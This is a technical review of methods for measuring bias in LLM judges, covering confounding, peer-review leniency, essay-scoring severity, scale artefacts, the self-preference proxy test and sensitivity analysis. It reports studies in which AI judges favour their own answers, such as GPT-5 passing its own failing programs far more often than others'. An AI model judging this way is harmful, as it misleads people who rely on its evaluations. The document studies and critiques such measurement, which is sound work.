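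### What to adjust for

Suppose a judge scores essays by two groups of writers, A and B, who have different first languages. Group B had poorer schooling, so its essays are one point worse on average. A harmless but unusual phrase appears in 80% of group B's essays and 10% of group A's. Within each group, the phrase is unrelated to quality. The judge assesses quality correctly, then takes off half a point whenever the phrase appears. The arithmetic is the same whether or not a first language can count as a cause.

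| Adjusted for | Gap between A and B | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.35 | The whole disparity in scores |
| Quality | 0.35 | The judge's unfairness |
| Quality and the phrase | 0 | Any response to group that bypasses the phrase |

Each figure is the correct answer to a different question. A school that wants to know how its pupils will fare needs the 1.35, and a developer who wants to repair the judge needs the 0.35. Reporting 1.35 as the judge's unfairness is omitted-variable bias, because it leaves out a legitimate reason for the scores to differ. Reporting 0 is included-variable bias, a form of over-control, because it controls for the phrase, which has no bearing on quality and is mostly a proxy for the group.

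Group affects the score through both schooling and the phrase. The data don't show which of these effects is legitimate, because that depends on what the score is for. In a test of standard written English, the phrase might count as an error, and the right measure of unfairness would then be 0.

Using human scores as the measure of quality can hide part of the unfairness. If human raters also penalize the phrase, by 0.3 points, the judge is only 0.2 points harsher than they are. Subtracting human scores from the judge's would then give a gap of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, although the true unfairness is 0.35.

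### AI-aided reviews of AI-aided papers

In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) asked whether reviewers who use AI are kinder to papers written with AI. They collected over 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine learning conferences and used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text came from a language model. They called a text "LLM-aided" if that share was above 15%, and "human" otherwise. At the latest ICLR conference in their data, 3.3% of papers and 26.7% of reviews were LLM-aided. The main analysis uses ICLR because it publishes its rejected papers, while the data from the other two conferences are mostly accepted papers.

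The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, suggest favouritism:

| | Human review | LLM-aided review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| LLM-aided paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

Sharma and colleagues model the rating as:

Rating = β₀ + β₁ × P + β₂ × R + β₃ × P × R + subject area + error

P is 1 for an LLM-aided paper and R is 1 for an LLM-aided review. β₂ is the leniency of LLM-aided reviews towards human papers, and β₃ is their extra leniency towards LLM-aided ones. The estimate of β₃ was 0.376 (95% confidence interval 0.221 to 0.532).

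This regression compares ratings of different papers, and the only paper characteristics it adjusts for are subject area and AI use. A stricter analysis took the 10,945 papers with at least one human and one LLM-aided review, and subtracted each paper's average human rating from its average LLM-aided rating. This cancels out the paper's quality, as in a column comparison. LLM-aided reviews were more lenient than human reviews by 0.340 points for LLM-aided papers and 0.244 points for human papers, so the extra leniency toward LLM-aided papers fell to 0.096 points (p = 0.058).

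Sharma and colleagues attribute the apparent favouritism to the mix of papers. They used the score from one randomly chosen human review of each paper as an indicator of quality, then compared the remaining reviews. Where the indicator was 3 or lower, LLM-aided reviews scored papers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, but for better papers the difference was close to zero. About 52% of LLM-aided papers were in this low-scoring group, compared with 28% of human papers. General leniency towards weak papers would create an apparent favouritism of roughly (0.52 − 0.28) × 0.45 = 0.11, which is enough to explain the remaining 0.096.

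The number of weak LLM-aided papers does not explain the fall from 0.376 to 0.096, because comparing reviews of the same paper does not change that number. Nearly all the fall came from LLM-aided papers, where estimated leniency dropped from 0.629 to 0.340. Perhaps the LLM-aided papers that drew LLM-aided reviews were better than the rest, or the papers with both kinds of review were unusual. Chance may also have played a part, since LLM-aided papers are rare.

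The study makes strong favouritism unlikely but does not rule out a modest amount. Within the middle quality bands, the regression still gave a significant β₃ of about 0.5. The same-paper comparison found no significant effect in any band, but its estimates ranged from −0.09 to +0.37 and each band contained only 29 to 173 LLM-aided papers. Among accepted papers, β₃ was 0.134, with an interval from −0.120 to 0.387 that includes both zero and the original estimate. Because acceptance depends on the ratings, looking only at accepted papers can also hide real differences.

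Comparing reviews of the same paper also fails to control for differences between reviewers. Reviewers choose whether to use AI, possibly after forming an opinion of the paper. In the study's data on metareviews, in which a senior reviewer recommends a decision, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher for LLM-aided metareviews at the same reviewer scores. But when GPT-4o alone wrote metareviews for 230 papers, it accepted 19.1% of them, whereas 46.5% were actually accepted. The model's own leniency is therefore unlikely to explain the higher odds. Sharma and colleagues suggest that senior reviewers may use AI mainly when they write acceptances, in which case the decision would affect whether they use AI.

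To remove human choice, they had GPT-4o review 540 papers from ICLR 2025. Its ratings exceeded those of human reviewers by 2.25 points for LLM-aided papers and 1.62 for human papers, a difference of 0.625 that looks like favouritism towards LLM-aided papers. However, GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or 7. A judge that gave every paper 6.5 without reading it would seem to favour LLM-aided papers by 0.97 points, because human reviewers rated them that much lower than human papers (4.15 against 5.12) in the two years of ICLR data. The 0.625 difference could therefore arise without any favouritism.

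### Traits of authors and manuscripts

Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, looked for traits that go with a difference between AI and human ratings. Four models rated 7,083 submissions to ICLR 2024, and the outcome was the AI rating minus the average human rating. The analysis used double machine learning, which works as follows:

1. A language model predicts each paper's average human rating from its text, after training on other papers. This prediction serves as a measure of quality and explains 37% of the variation in human ratings.
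2. For a trait such as title length, the analysis compares the top third of papers with the bottom third.
3. Machine learning models estimate each paper's chance of being in the top third, and the outcome to expect in either third, given its predicted rating, field and other traits. Each model is applied only to papers that it was not trained on.
4. A formula combines the two estimates so that small errors in them largely cancel. It gives the most weight to papers that could plausibly have been in either group.

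The method does not assume linear relationships among the measured variables, but unmeasured variables can still bias its estimates. The table gives some of the contrasts in rating points, and an asterisk marks those that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Trait | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at top institutions | −0.089* | −0.077* | −0.069 | −0.075* |
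| Authors in English-speaking countries | −0.065* | −0.026 | 0.037 | 0.002 |
| Authors in industry | −0.077* | 0.004 | 0.045 | 0.104* |
| Female authors | 0.020 | −0.014 | −0.023 | −0.041 |
| Long title | 0.913* | 0.828* | 0.742* | 0.755* |
| Many formulas | −0.097* | −0.169* | −0.139* | −0.291* |

Qin and colleagues repeated the analysis twice, once without the field of research and once with a rating predictor given only the first 512 tokens of the combined title, abstract and introduction. Every starred contrast in the table stayed significant and kept the same sign both times. Gemini's contrast for top institutions became significant only when they left out field.

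Other manuscript traits were much less stable. With the shorter predictor, Claude's contrast for papers with many citations went from −0.141 to −0.558, and its contrast for long appendices went from −0.233 to −0.730. This is likely because AI ratings are compressed. All four models rated weak papers much higher than the human reviewers did and were closer to them on better papers, although part of that pattern is an artefact of grouping papers by the same human ratings used in the comparison. If AI ratings rise too slowly with quality, any trait of good papers will have a negative contrast unless the predictor captures the associated quality, and a predictor given less of the paper will capture less of that quality.

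The contrast for top institutions could have the same cause. If AI ratings rise by half a point for each point of quality, and papers from top institutions are better by 0.16 points in ways the predictor missed, the contrast will be −0.08 even if prestige has no effect on the AI ratings. The contrast could also arise because human reviewers recognize and favour prestigious authors. Comparing the two sets of ratings cannot separate these explanations, but randomly assigning author names to papers can.

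The results on language are harder to interpret. The study counts authors as native English speakers if they are listed in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand or Ireland, so a Brazilian working in Boston counts as one. Only Claude showed a significant difference, and it was slightly less generous to papers from English-speaking countries, the opposite of the usual concern. Qin and colleagues also cite work by Zhu and co-authors in which two models had opposite language preferences when evaluating papers in the humanities and social sciences.

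Included-variable bias may also have hidden an effect of language. The contrasts between author groups adjust for manuscript traits, including average sentence length. DeepSeek and GPT-5 mini were more generous than human reviewers to papers with long sentences, by 0.082 and 0.119 points. If authors in English-speaking countries write longer sentences, part of their advantage with these two models comes from sentence length, and the adjustment removes that part. The near-zero contrasts for these models therefore do not show that they treat both groups equally.

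### Severity in essay scoring

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) applied the methods that educational testing uses on human examiners to LLM judges. The preregistered study made 110,571 calls to 12 judges, which scored 977 Brazilian practice essays in Portuguese and 1,400 English essays from the public ASAP collection.

Judges differed widely in severity, meaning how high or low they score in general. On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below. Their correlations with human scores were still similar, at 0.50 and 0.53, because shifting every score by the same amount does not change a correlation. Moving from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points. A school that changed versions between two year groups would therefore see a large gap between the groups' scores even if their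 essays were equally good.

Severity can also affect groups unequally even when every essay loses the same number of points. A group whose essays cluster just above the pass mark loses far more passes than one whose essays are well above it. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed under the most severe of the cheap judges. Correcting that judge's average offset with 100 human-scored essays reduced wrongful fails to 10% of all essays, although another 16% then passed wrongly.

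A judge shows differential functioning if it gives different scores to equally good essays from different groups. Sunkavalli tested for this by comparing the two collections of essays, after putting their human scores on a common scale. Five of the 11 judges that scored both were significantly more severe on one than on the other, with shifts from −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations. These shifts are not evidence of bias against a language, because the collections also differ in genre, writers, human raters and rubric. On the same Brazilian essays, replacing the five sub-scores with one overall score changed severity by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations. Neither collection records the writers' demographics, so Sunkavalli could not test for bias between groups of people.

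The study still shows how matching on human scores can mislead such a test. On the Brazilian essays, judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Some of this is regression to the mean. An essay with a very low human score is more likely than others to have been marked too harshly, so even a perfect judge would score it higher.

Each ASAP essay has two independent human ratings. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by the first rating and compared the judges' scores with the second, which is a better test because the second rating's errors are unrelated to the sorting. On one of the four sets of essays, all 11 judges still overrated weak essays relative to strong ones, and the median difference across the quality range was 0.72 points on a five-point range. The same pattern appeared in a second set, was absent in a third, and reversed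 in the fourth. Sharma and colleagues took the same precaution by excluding the review they used as the indicator of quality from their comparison.

Compression affects comparisons between groups even if the judge knows nothing about the writers. It would narrow the gap between a group with weaker essays and one with stronger essays on the first two sets, and widen it on the fourth. An analyst who saw only average scores could mistake either effect for a response to group membership.

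### Bounded scales and false interactions

β₃ in the peer-review model is a difference between two differences. Comparing the two assumes that a point means the same everywhere on the scale, which the ends of the scale can prevent. Suppose a judge adds one point to any text labelled as human-written, and scores cannot exceed 10. A text that deserves 6 moves up to 7, but one that deserves 9.5 can only reach 10. If group A's texts deserve 6 and group B's deserve 9.5, the label seems to be worth 1 point to group A and 0.5 to group B. The analyst finds an interaction of half a point between label and group, although the judge applied the same rule to everyone.

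A judge that avoids the bottom of a scale causes a similar problem. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots reinforce one-sided emotional attachment, had two judges score the same conversations. One judge hardly ever gave a 0, which raised the scores of the control conversations and left less room for a difference between treatment and control. It found 12 of the 24 planned contrasts significant, while the other judge found 22. The two judges ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. But the number of negative contrasts, in which the controls scored higher, rose from one with the other judge to eight with this one, because a floor can also reverse a difference. Suppose three control conversations deserve 0, 0 and 2, and three treatment conversations deserve 1 each. The treatment average should be a third of a point higher, but a judge that never gives a 0 scores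 the controls 1, 1 and 2, which makes the control average a third of a point higher.

Rounding can make two traits appear to interact when they don't. Suppose a text deserves 3.0, and each of two traits adds 0.3 to the judge's unrounded score. With either trait alone, the score is 3.3, which rounds to 3. With both, it is 3.6, which rounds to 4. In the reported scores, neither trait has any effect alone, but together they add a full point.

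*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often audits find false interactions between traits. Language models answered questionnaires about invented people who varied in gender, caste, religion and other traits. The researchers then used these answers to construct data in which traits had separate effects but no interactions, so any interaction an audit found had to be false. A regression with interaction terms and robust standard errors found a false interaction in 9.3% of unrounded data sets and, in separate simulations, 99.3% of rounded ones. The researchers' own method, which compares each combination of traits with the sum of the traits' separate effects, had rates of 8.7% and 20.0%.

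Many audits use a looser criterion that produces false interactions even without rounding. They report an interaction when a combination of traits is further from the average than either trait alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. A Muslim woman is then √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the average, further than either trait alone, although the two effects have only added up. A common version of this criterion flagged an average of 66 false interactions among the 738 combinations in each data set.

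How a judge spreads its verdicts over the scale can also distort comparisons with people. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, compared human and AI labels of news articles as left (0), centre (1) or right (2). Going from the lower to the upper quartile of sentiment towards Donald Trump moved human labels to the right by 0.135, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.255 and Llama 3.3's by 0.316. Chatterjee adjusted for the topics in each article and assumed that they account for all confounding. The AI models may give more weight to sentiment than people do, but a model that seldom chooses "centre" would also show larger effects of almost anything. Llama also supplied the sentiment scores, so its misreadings could affect both those scores and its labels.

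A simple way to check whether a ceiling effect explains a shift in scores is to look for the shift away from the top of the scale. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) does this for downward shifts in judges' scores on a five-point rubric. The shifts were somewhat larger near the top, as a ceiling effect would predict. But scores away from the top still fell by an average of 0.227 points (95% confidence interval 0.098 to 0.343), so a ceiling effect could not be the whole explanation.

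In the study by Sharma and colleagues, most papers scored far from both ends of the scale, but the scale's steps are uneven. ICLR reviewers could choose only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, so a reviewer who moves every paper up one step adds two points to a paper at 3 and one to a paper at 5. Since the estimated favouritism within papers was only 0.096 points, this spacing alone could create or conceal an effect of that size. Counting steps instead of points would show whether it did.

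## Matched comparisons on questions the judge gets wrong

Some tasks, unlike peer reviews and essays, have an answer key. On these tasks, researchers can select the questions a judge answered wrongly and measure how often it still votes for its own answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues used this rate to measure harmful self-preference. But a judge that could not solve a question may be guessing when it votes, and will then choose its own answer about 50% of the time even without any preference for itself.

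Some judges come very close to this. On AlpacaEval prompts where its own answer was the worse of the two, Qwen 2.5 0.5B gave that answer an average vote probability of 49.8%. When Roytburg and colleagues replaced it with a worse answer from another model, the figure was 50.0%.

### Measuring uncertainty

To show that guessing explains a judge's votes, a researcher needs a measure of how uncertain the judge is. There are three common ones.

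- *Entropy of the vote.* If the judge votes for answer A with probability p, the entropy is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 when p is 0.5, 0.72 when p is 0.8, and 0.14 when p is 0.98.
- *Disagreement across repeats.* The researcher runs the same comparison several times with some randomness and counts how often the verdict changes. For free-text responses, *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026) describes semantic entropy, which first groups the responses by meaning so that a change of wording does not count as a change of mind.
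- *Stated confidence.* The researcher asks the judge how likely an answer is to be correct, as a percentage or in words such as "high".

Entropy can overstate a judge's uncertainty when it is computed from probabilities averaged over several runs or several judges. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes a measure that averages the probabilities of a panel of judges before computing the entropy. If one judge gives A a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.05, the average is 0.5 and the entropy is 1, although each judge is nearly certain. The same thing happens when one judge's probabilities are averaged over the two orders of presentation, as Roytburg and colleagues do. If a judge always picks the first answer with certainty, each answer's average probability is 0.5 and the entropy is again 1, the highest possible value.

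Entropy is also of little use when the judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that this reasoning settles the decision before the judge reaches the verdict token, so the token's probability reveals little about the decision. *VERDI* (2026) found that when answers were in a structured data format, at least 99.4% of token probabilities were above 0.999.

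Asking the same judge repeatedly may not correct its errors, because a judge can be consistently wrong. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled the same judges several times on a deliberately tricky benchmark. The Qwen3 judges' errors correlated at 0.94 or more across repeats, and a majority vote of five runs raised the smallest judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Polling different judges helps, but less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent ones.

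### Uncertainty depends on whose answer the judge sees

All three measures can change with who wrote the answer, so they are poor variables to hold fixed. Entropy is computed from the judge's vote, so adjusting for it means adjusting for a quantity computed from the outcome. For example, if a judge raises its vote from 0.5 to 0.8 because an answer is its own, the entropy falls from 1 to 0.72.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested stated confidence more directly. It gave six open models a question and placed the same proposed answer in either the model's own turn of the conversation or the user's. Average confidence was higher in the model's own turn by 15.8 percentage points when measured by the probability of the word "true", by 18.1 when the model gave a percentage, and by 26.8 when it chose a verbal label.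 The models may have been doubting the user as well as trusting themselves. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models tended to stick with an initial answer that they could see, but not when the prompt attributed it to another model, which fits self-trust a little better.

A model can also be more confident in its own answers when it isn't told who wrote them. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026), stated confidence was 0.044 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a model's own wrong answer than for another model's wrong answer to the same question. Kim and Kang point out that the model may believe its own wrong answer, whoever presents it. They also found that token probabilities depend heavily on the surrounding text. The same answers had an average token score of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732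 after the prompt that originally produced them.

A safer approach would measure the judge's uncertainty before it sees either answer, for example by having it solve the question several times and checking how much its solutions vary. Who wrote the answers cannot then affect the measurement.

### The proxy test

Roytburg and colleagues avoid having to measure uncertainty. They compare the judge's vote for its own bad answer with its vote for someone else's bad answer to the same question. The test works as follows:

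1. The judge and a reference model answer the same question. An answer key, a set of program tests or a panel of other models decides which answer is better.
2. The researchers split the questions in two. A vote for the judge's own answer is legitimate self-preference if that answer is better and illegitimate if it is worse. They keep the questions where it is worse.
3. For each of these, they find a proxy, which is an answer from another model that was also worse than the reference answer.
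4. The judge compares the proxy with the same reference answer, in both orders. If there are several proxies, the researchers average the votes.
5. They subtract the vote for the proxy from the vote for the judge's own answer, average the differences, and run a paired t-test of whether the average is above zero.

Because both votes concern the same question and the same reference answer, a hard question raises or lowers both.

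They applied the test to data from four earlier studies, covering 16 models, nine data sets and 37,448 evaluation pairs. The mathematics, general knowledge and code data came from Chen, Wei and colleagues. The AlpacaEval, translation and truthfulness data came from Chen, Wang and colleagues, whose gold judges decided which answer was better. The news summaries came from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, with GPT-5 deciding which summary was better, and the reading-comprehension questions came from Mahbub and Feng. The table gives some of the results. The vote for the proxy is the judge's vote for its own answer minus the published difference.

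| Judge | Task | Vote for own worse answer | Vote for proxy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | MATH-500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Reading comprehension | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 |
| GPT-4 | CNN news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

About half of Gemma's apparent self-preference remains in the matched comparison. Qwen 2.5 7B favored another model's wrong answers more often than its own, so its original 30.0% was not evidence of self-preference. Across all 54 combinations of judge and task, 28 differences were significantly above zero and 21 were zero or negative.

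These counts show only approximately how common self-preference is. The t-test treats comparisons as independent, but one judge's 2,261 AlpacaEval comparisons come from at most 805 prompts, which makes its p-value too small. The counts can also miss self-preference when there are few questions. Qwen 2.5 7B showed a 9.4-point difference in mathematics, but with only 29 questions it was not significant (p = 0.051).

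### What the 89.6% figure measures

In the abstract, Roytburg and colleagues write that 51% of earlier findings remain significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass". In the introduction, they attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to evaluator uncertainty, which the test removes. These descriptions are nearly opposites, since the abstract assigns the 89.6% to the findings that survive the test.

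The paper's main table supports the introduction's arithmetic. The average relative reduction is 89.6% over the 50 rows that exclude news summaries, and 93.5% over all 54. If every row counts equally, the rows that remain significant contain only about 54% of the original self-votes. Averaging the votes before taking a ratio gives a reduction of 88%, similar to the introduction's figure. Over the same 50 rows, the average vote for the judge's own worse answer is 38.8%, and the average difference from the proxy is 4.8 points. The reduction would be 85% if negative rows counted as zero instead of offsetting positive ones.

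The earlier studies reported how often a judge backed its own bad answers, and the proxy test adds the missing control group. If 40% of patients recover on a drug and 35% recover without it, the drug's effect is only the 5-point difference. Similarly, most of the original figure was the judge's ordinary error rate on hard questions. The remaining difference is the total effect of authorship on those questions, including any part that runs through uncertainty or familiarity. The result therefore does not show that 89.6% of self-preference runs through uncertainty.

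The proxy votes also do not show that the judge was uncertain, because a judge can back a wrong answer with complete confidence. Roytburg and colleagues used entropy as separate evidence. In 41 of 56 experiments, judges' votes had higher entropy on the questions where their own answers were worse, which fits the idea that they were guessing on some of them. A judge's average entropy when judging itself also had a correlation of 0.85 with its average entropy when judging a proxy, and they concluded that its confidence does not change between the two.

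The second argument is weak because two quantities can correlate strongly even when one is always higher than the other. Entropy also does not depend on the direction of the vote. A judge that votes 0.8 for its own wrong answers and 0.2 for other models' wrong answers has an entropy of 0.72 in both cases, even though it strongly prefers its own.

### Two wrong answers may not be equally wrong

The proxy test matches answers only on whether they are right or wrong, so a subtle slip in the last line of a proof counts the same as nonsense. Suppose a judge votes for subtly wrong answers with probability 0.5 and obviously wrong ones with probability 0.3, whoever wrote them. If 80% of its own errors and 40% of the proxies' errors are subtle, it will vote for its own wrong answers 46% of the time and the proxies' 38% of the time. The test will then show 8 points of self-preference when there is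 none. If the two percentages of subtle errors are swapped, so that the judge's own errors are the cruder ones, the test will show −8 points.

Better models make subtler errors. In code, Pombal and colleagues found that 65% of the tests GPT-5's programs failed were cases where a panel of 12 judges was less than 70% accurate, compared with 19% for the small Gemma 3 4B. Stronger judges might therefore seem to favour themselves because their proxies' answers are easier to dismiss. On the general-knowledge questions, the difference does rise steadily with size in the Qwen 2.5 family, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B one.

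Roytburg and colleagues defend the matching by showing that a judge's success rate correlates at 0.85 with that of its proxies. They address the problem more directly by rerunning the test with only the two proxies closest to the judge in overall accuracy. They describe the results as consistent with the main ones, but the estimates for the judges with the most self-preference fell considerably.

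| Judge | All proxies | Two closest in accuracy | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 12.8 (1.7) | 7.9 (3.8) | 7.9 (2.5) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 11.6 (1.7) | 3.9 (3.9) | 11.8 (2.4) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4 (1.8) | 2.1 (3.2) | 13.5 (2.3) |

*Differences in percentage points, averaged over mathematics, knowledge and code, with standard errors in brackets.*

With proxies of similar accuracy, only Qwen 2.5 72B has a difference more than two standard errors above zero. One problem with this check is that its figures for the full set of proxies do not match the main results. For example, Gemma 2 27B has a positive difference on all three tasks in the main table but an average difference of −6.8 points in the check.

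When there is no answer key, as with the news summaries, the match can be loose. GPT-4's proxies included DeepSeek-V3 and two models with 405 billion parameters. A summary from one of these may be worse than the reference summary but much better than GPT-4's. This would explain why GPT-4 gave the proxies 67.0% of its vote and its own summaries 49.2%, whether or not it also favored its own.

### When the judge shares the mistake

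A judge may also vote for its own wrong answer because it still believes the answer is right. Suppose it votes with probability 0.8 for any answer that reaches its own mistaken conclusion, and with probability 0.4 for any other wrong answer. If 30% of proxies reach the same conclusion, the average vote for a proxy is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52. The measured difference is then 0.8 − 0.52 = 0.28, or 28 percentage points, even though the judge would treat the same mistake equally no matter who made it.

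Roytburg and colleagues define self-preference as the extra probability that a judge assigns to its own inferior answer compared with another model's similarly inferior one. The 28 points are self-preference by that definition, and they are a mediated effect. Authorship determines the answer's conclusion, and the judge votes for that conclusion because it matches the judge's belief. Hiding the author's name would not remove the 28 points, but using a judge with different beliefs would.

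Comparing the judge's answer with proxies that reach the same wrong conclusion blocks this path. In the last column of the table above, differences of 8 to 14 points remain for the three large judges, so a shared final answer does not explain their preference. The differences for the other eight judges are all below zero. The reasoning that leads to the answer can still vary, and a judge may favor its own reasoning because it contains intermediate mistakes that the judge also makes.

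The choice of proxy models also matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models are more likely to give the same wrong answer when they come from the same developer or when they are individually more accurate. A proxy from the judge's own family will often share the judge's mistaken belief, and the comparison then won't detect any part of the preference that comes from that belief. Roytburg and colleagues found that leaving out same-family proxies barely changed the average result, so this was probably a minor problem in their data.

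### Selecting the questions a judge fails

A judge's failures cluster on hard questions. Pairing each answer with a proxy answer to the same question keeps difficulty from confounding the comparison, but the two answers can still differ in plausibility and shared belief.

Selecting questions that the judge gets wrong also makes it harder to compare judges. In the mathematics test, Qwen 2.5 72B had 20 wrong answers and Llama 3.2 3B had 144. The larger model failed mostly on the hardest questions, so a higher figure for that model may be due to the difficulty of the questions as much as to the judge. A fairer ranking would use only questions that both judges failed.

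A further check would be to run the same comparison on questions where the judge and the proxy both beat the reference answer. A judge that favours its own authorship should support its own good answers more than those of other models. The answers would still differ in quality, but correct solutions to a mathematics problem vary less in plausibility than incorrect ones.

### Newer judges

Most of the models in the proxy test are old, including Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and GPT-3.5, and the newest judge is Llama 4 Scout from 2025. The panels with more recent judges, such as the medical one in which Ansari and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, do not match on wrong answers. The crossed panel in which Awuni and colleagues found same-family lifts does not either. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), GPT-5 favoured GPT-4o-mini's answers by 5.3 points and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's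 by 7.6, after subtracting both the human preference and the excess preference of six unrelated judges. These figures combine good and bad answers.

Pombal and colleagues ran the closest experiment on newer models. Their judges decided whether a program would pass each of a set of tests, and the researchers ran the tests to check. The table shows how often judges said "pass" on tests that the program failed.

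| Judge | Own programs | Programs from other families |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% |

GPT-5's result differs greatly from the older judges' results. Guessing cannot explain much of the 38.0%, because GPT-5 almost never passed other families' failures. Pombal and colleagues then kept only the tests that GPT-5 and one other model had both failed, which is close to Roytburg and colleagues' design. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own failure as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12.3 times as likely to pass its own as Qwen3 235B's. The confidence intervals were wide, but neither went below 3.

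The preference was much weaker on other tasks. On medical conversations, where a majority vote of five models served as the answer key, the corresponding ratios for GPT-5 ranged from 1.3 to 1.5. On simple instructions such as "no commas", GPT-5 wrongly passed 7 of its own 32 failures (21.9%), but the sample was too small to distinguish this rate from the 14.9% for other families.

A shared mistake could plausibly explain the result on code. If GPT-5 misread the task when it wrote a program, it may misread it the same way when it checks the program. Among nine open models, Pombal and colleagues found a higher ratio for programs the judge recognized as its own (1.88) than for its other programs (0.72). But a program that a judge recognizes may also be one it would write again, with the same bug. Their both-failed comparison requires only that two programs fail the same test, so it cannot separate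 the effect of recognition from that of a shared mistake. Giving GPT-5 another model's program with the same bug would come closer to separating them.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, match answers differently and apply their method to 20 recent models. Two other models score every answer out of 10, and two answers count as equal in quality if their average scores are within 0.25 of each other. The measure of bias is how often a judge picks its own answer from such pairs, minus a baseline from pairs that exclude its answers. A judge that voted at random would show no bias on this measure, so the study drops any judge that picks the better answer in fewer than 80% of clear-cut pairs. Several of the remaining judges still strongly favoured their own answers.

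Many of the "equal" pairs probably differ in quality by more than the 0.25-point cutoff, because the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer. The study still provides evidence that self-preference in capable judges is not just a result of guessing.

### Correlations across judges

Some researchers look for the role of uncertainty by comparing judges. Yang, Hou and Yang plotted the accuracy of eight judges against how often each changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, and found a correlation of −0.957. The least accurate judge, Qwen3 1.7B, reversed 32.0% of its verdicts, while the MiniMax judges reversed between 11.7% and 14.7%. Yang, Hou and Yang describe this as an association and do not claim to have found a mechanism.

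Part of the correlation follows from how the two measures are defined. When a judge reverses its verdict on a pair with one right answer, it must be wrong in one of the two orders, so a judge that reverses 32% of its verdicts can average at most 84% accuracy across both orders. The eight judges also come from only two model families, so any other difference between the Qwen3 and MiniMax models could produce much of the pattern.

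Even a perfect correlation across judges would not show how certainty relates to bias within a single judge. Suppose a weak judge is certain on 40% of items and a strong judge on 90%. Each favours its own answers only when it is certain, the weak judge by 0.20 and the strong one by 0.05. The weak judge's average self-preference is then 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08, and the strong judge's is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The judge that is certain more often is less biased on average, even though each judge is biased only on items it is certain about. A developer who relied on the comparison across judges and made the weak judge certain on more items would increase its bias.

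The same caution applies to the finding that larger models have more self-preference, and to the 0.85 correlation in entropy, in which each data point is a whole experiment. Testing whether uncertainty matters within a single judge requires comparing that judge's items with one another. The data from the proxy test would allow this, because each question has its own difference between the vote for the judge's answer and the vote for the proxy. Relating those differences to how consistently the judge solves each question would show on which questions the preference occurs. Finding out whether uncertainty causes the preference would take experiments that raise uncertainty directly.

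## Bounds on what unmeasured confounding could explain

Every comparison described so far leaves something unmeasured, such as how plausible a wrong answer looks or how clearly a text is written. A sensitivity analysis is a calculation of how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to produce the observed result on its own. It cannot rule out such a confounder, so someone who knows the subject has to judge whether one that strong is plausible.

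The idea of bounding unmeasured confounding comes from the debate over smoking. As Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026) recount in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, Cornfield and co-authors considered in 1959 whether some other factor could explain smokers' ninefold risk of lung cancer. Such a factor would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers, and nobody had found one.

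### The E-value

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, turned this argument into a general formula. Let A be how many times as common a hidden trait is in one group as in the other, and B how many times as likely the outcome is with the trait as without it. Confounding by that trait can multiply the ratio between the groups' outcomes by at most:

A × B / (A + B − 1)

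The E-value is the size that A and B must reach, if they are equal, to account for the whole of an observed risk ratio RR:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

A risk ratio of 2.5 has an E-value of 4.44. If the ratio is below 1, the analyst takes its reciprocal first.

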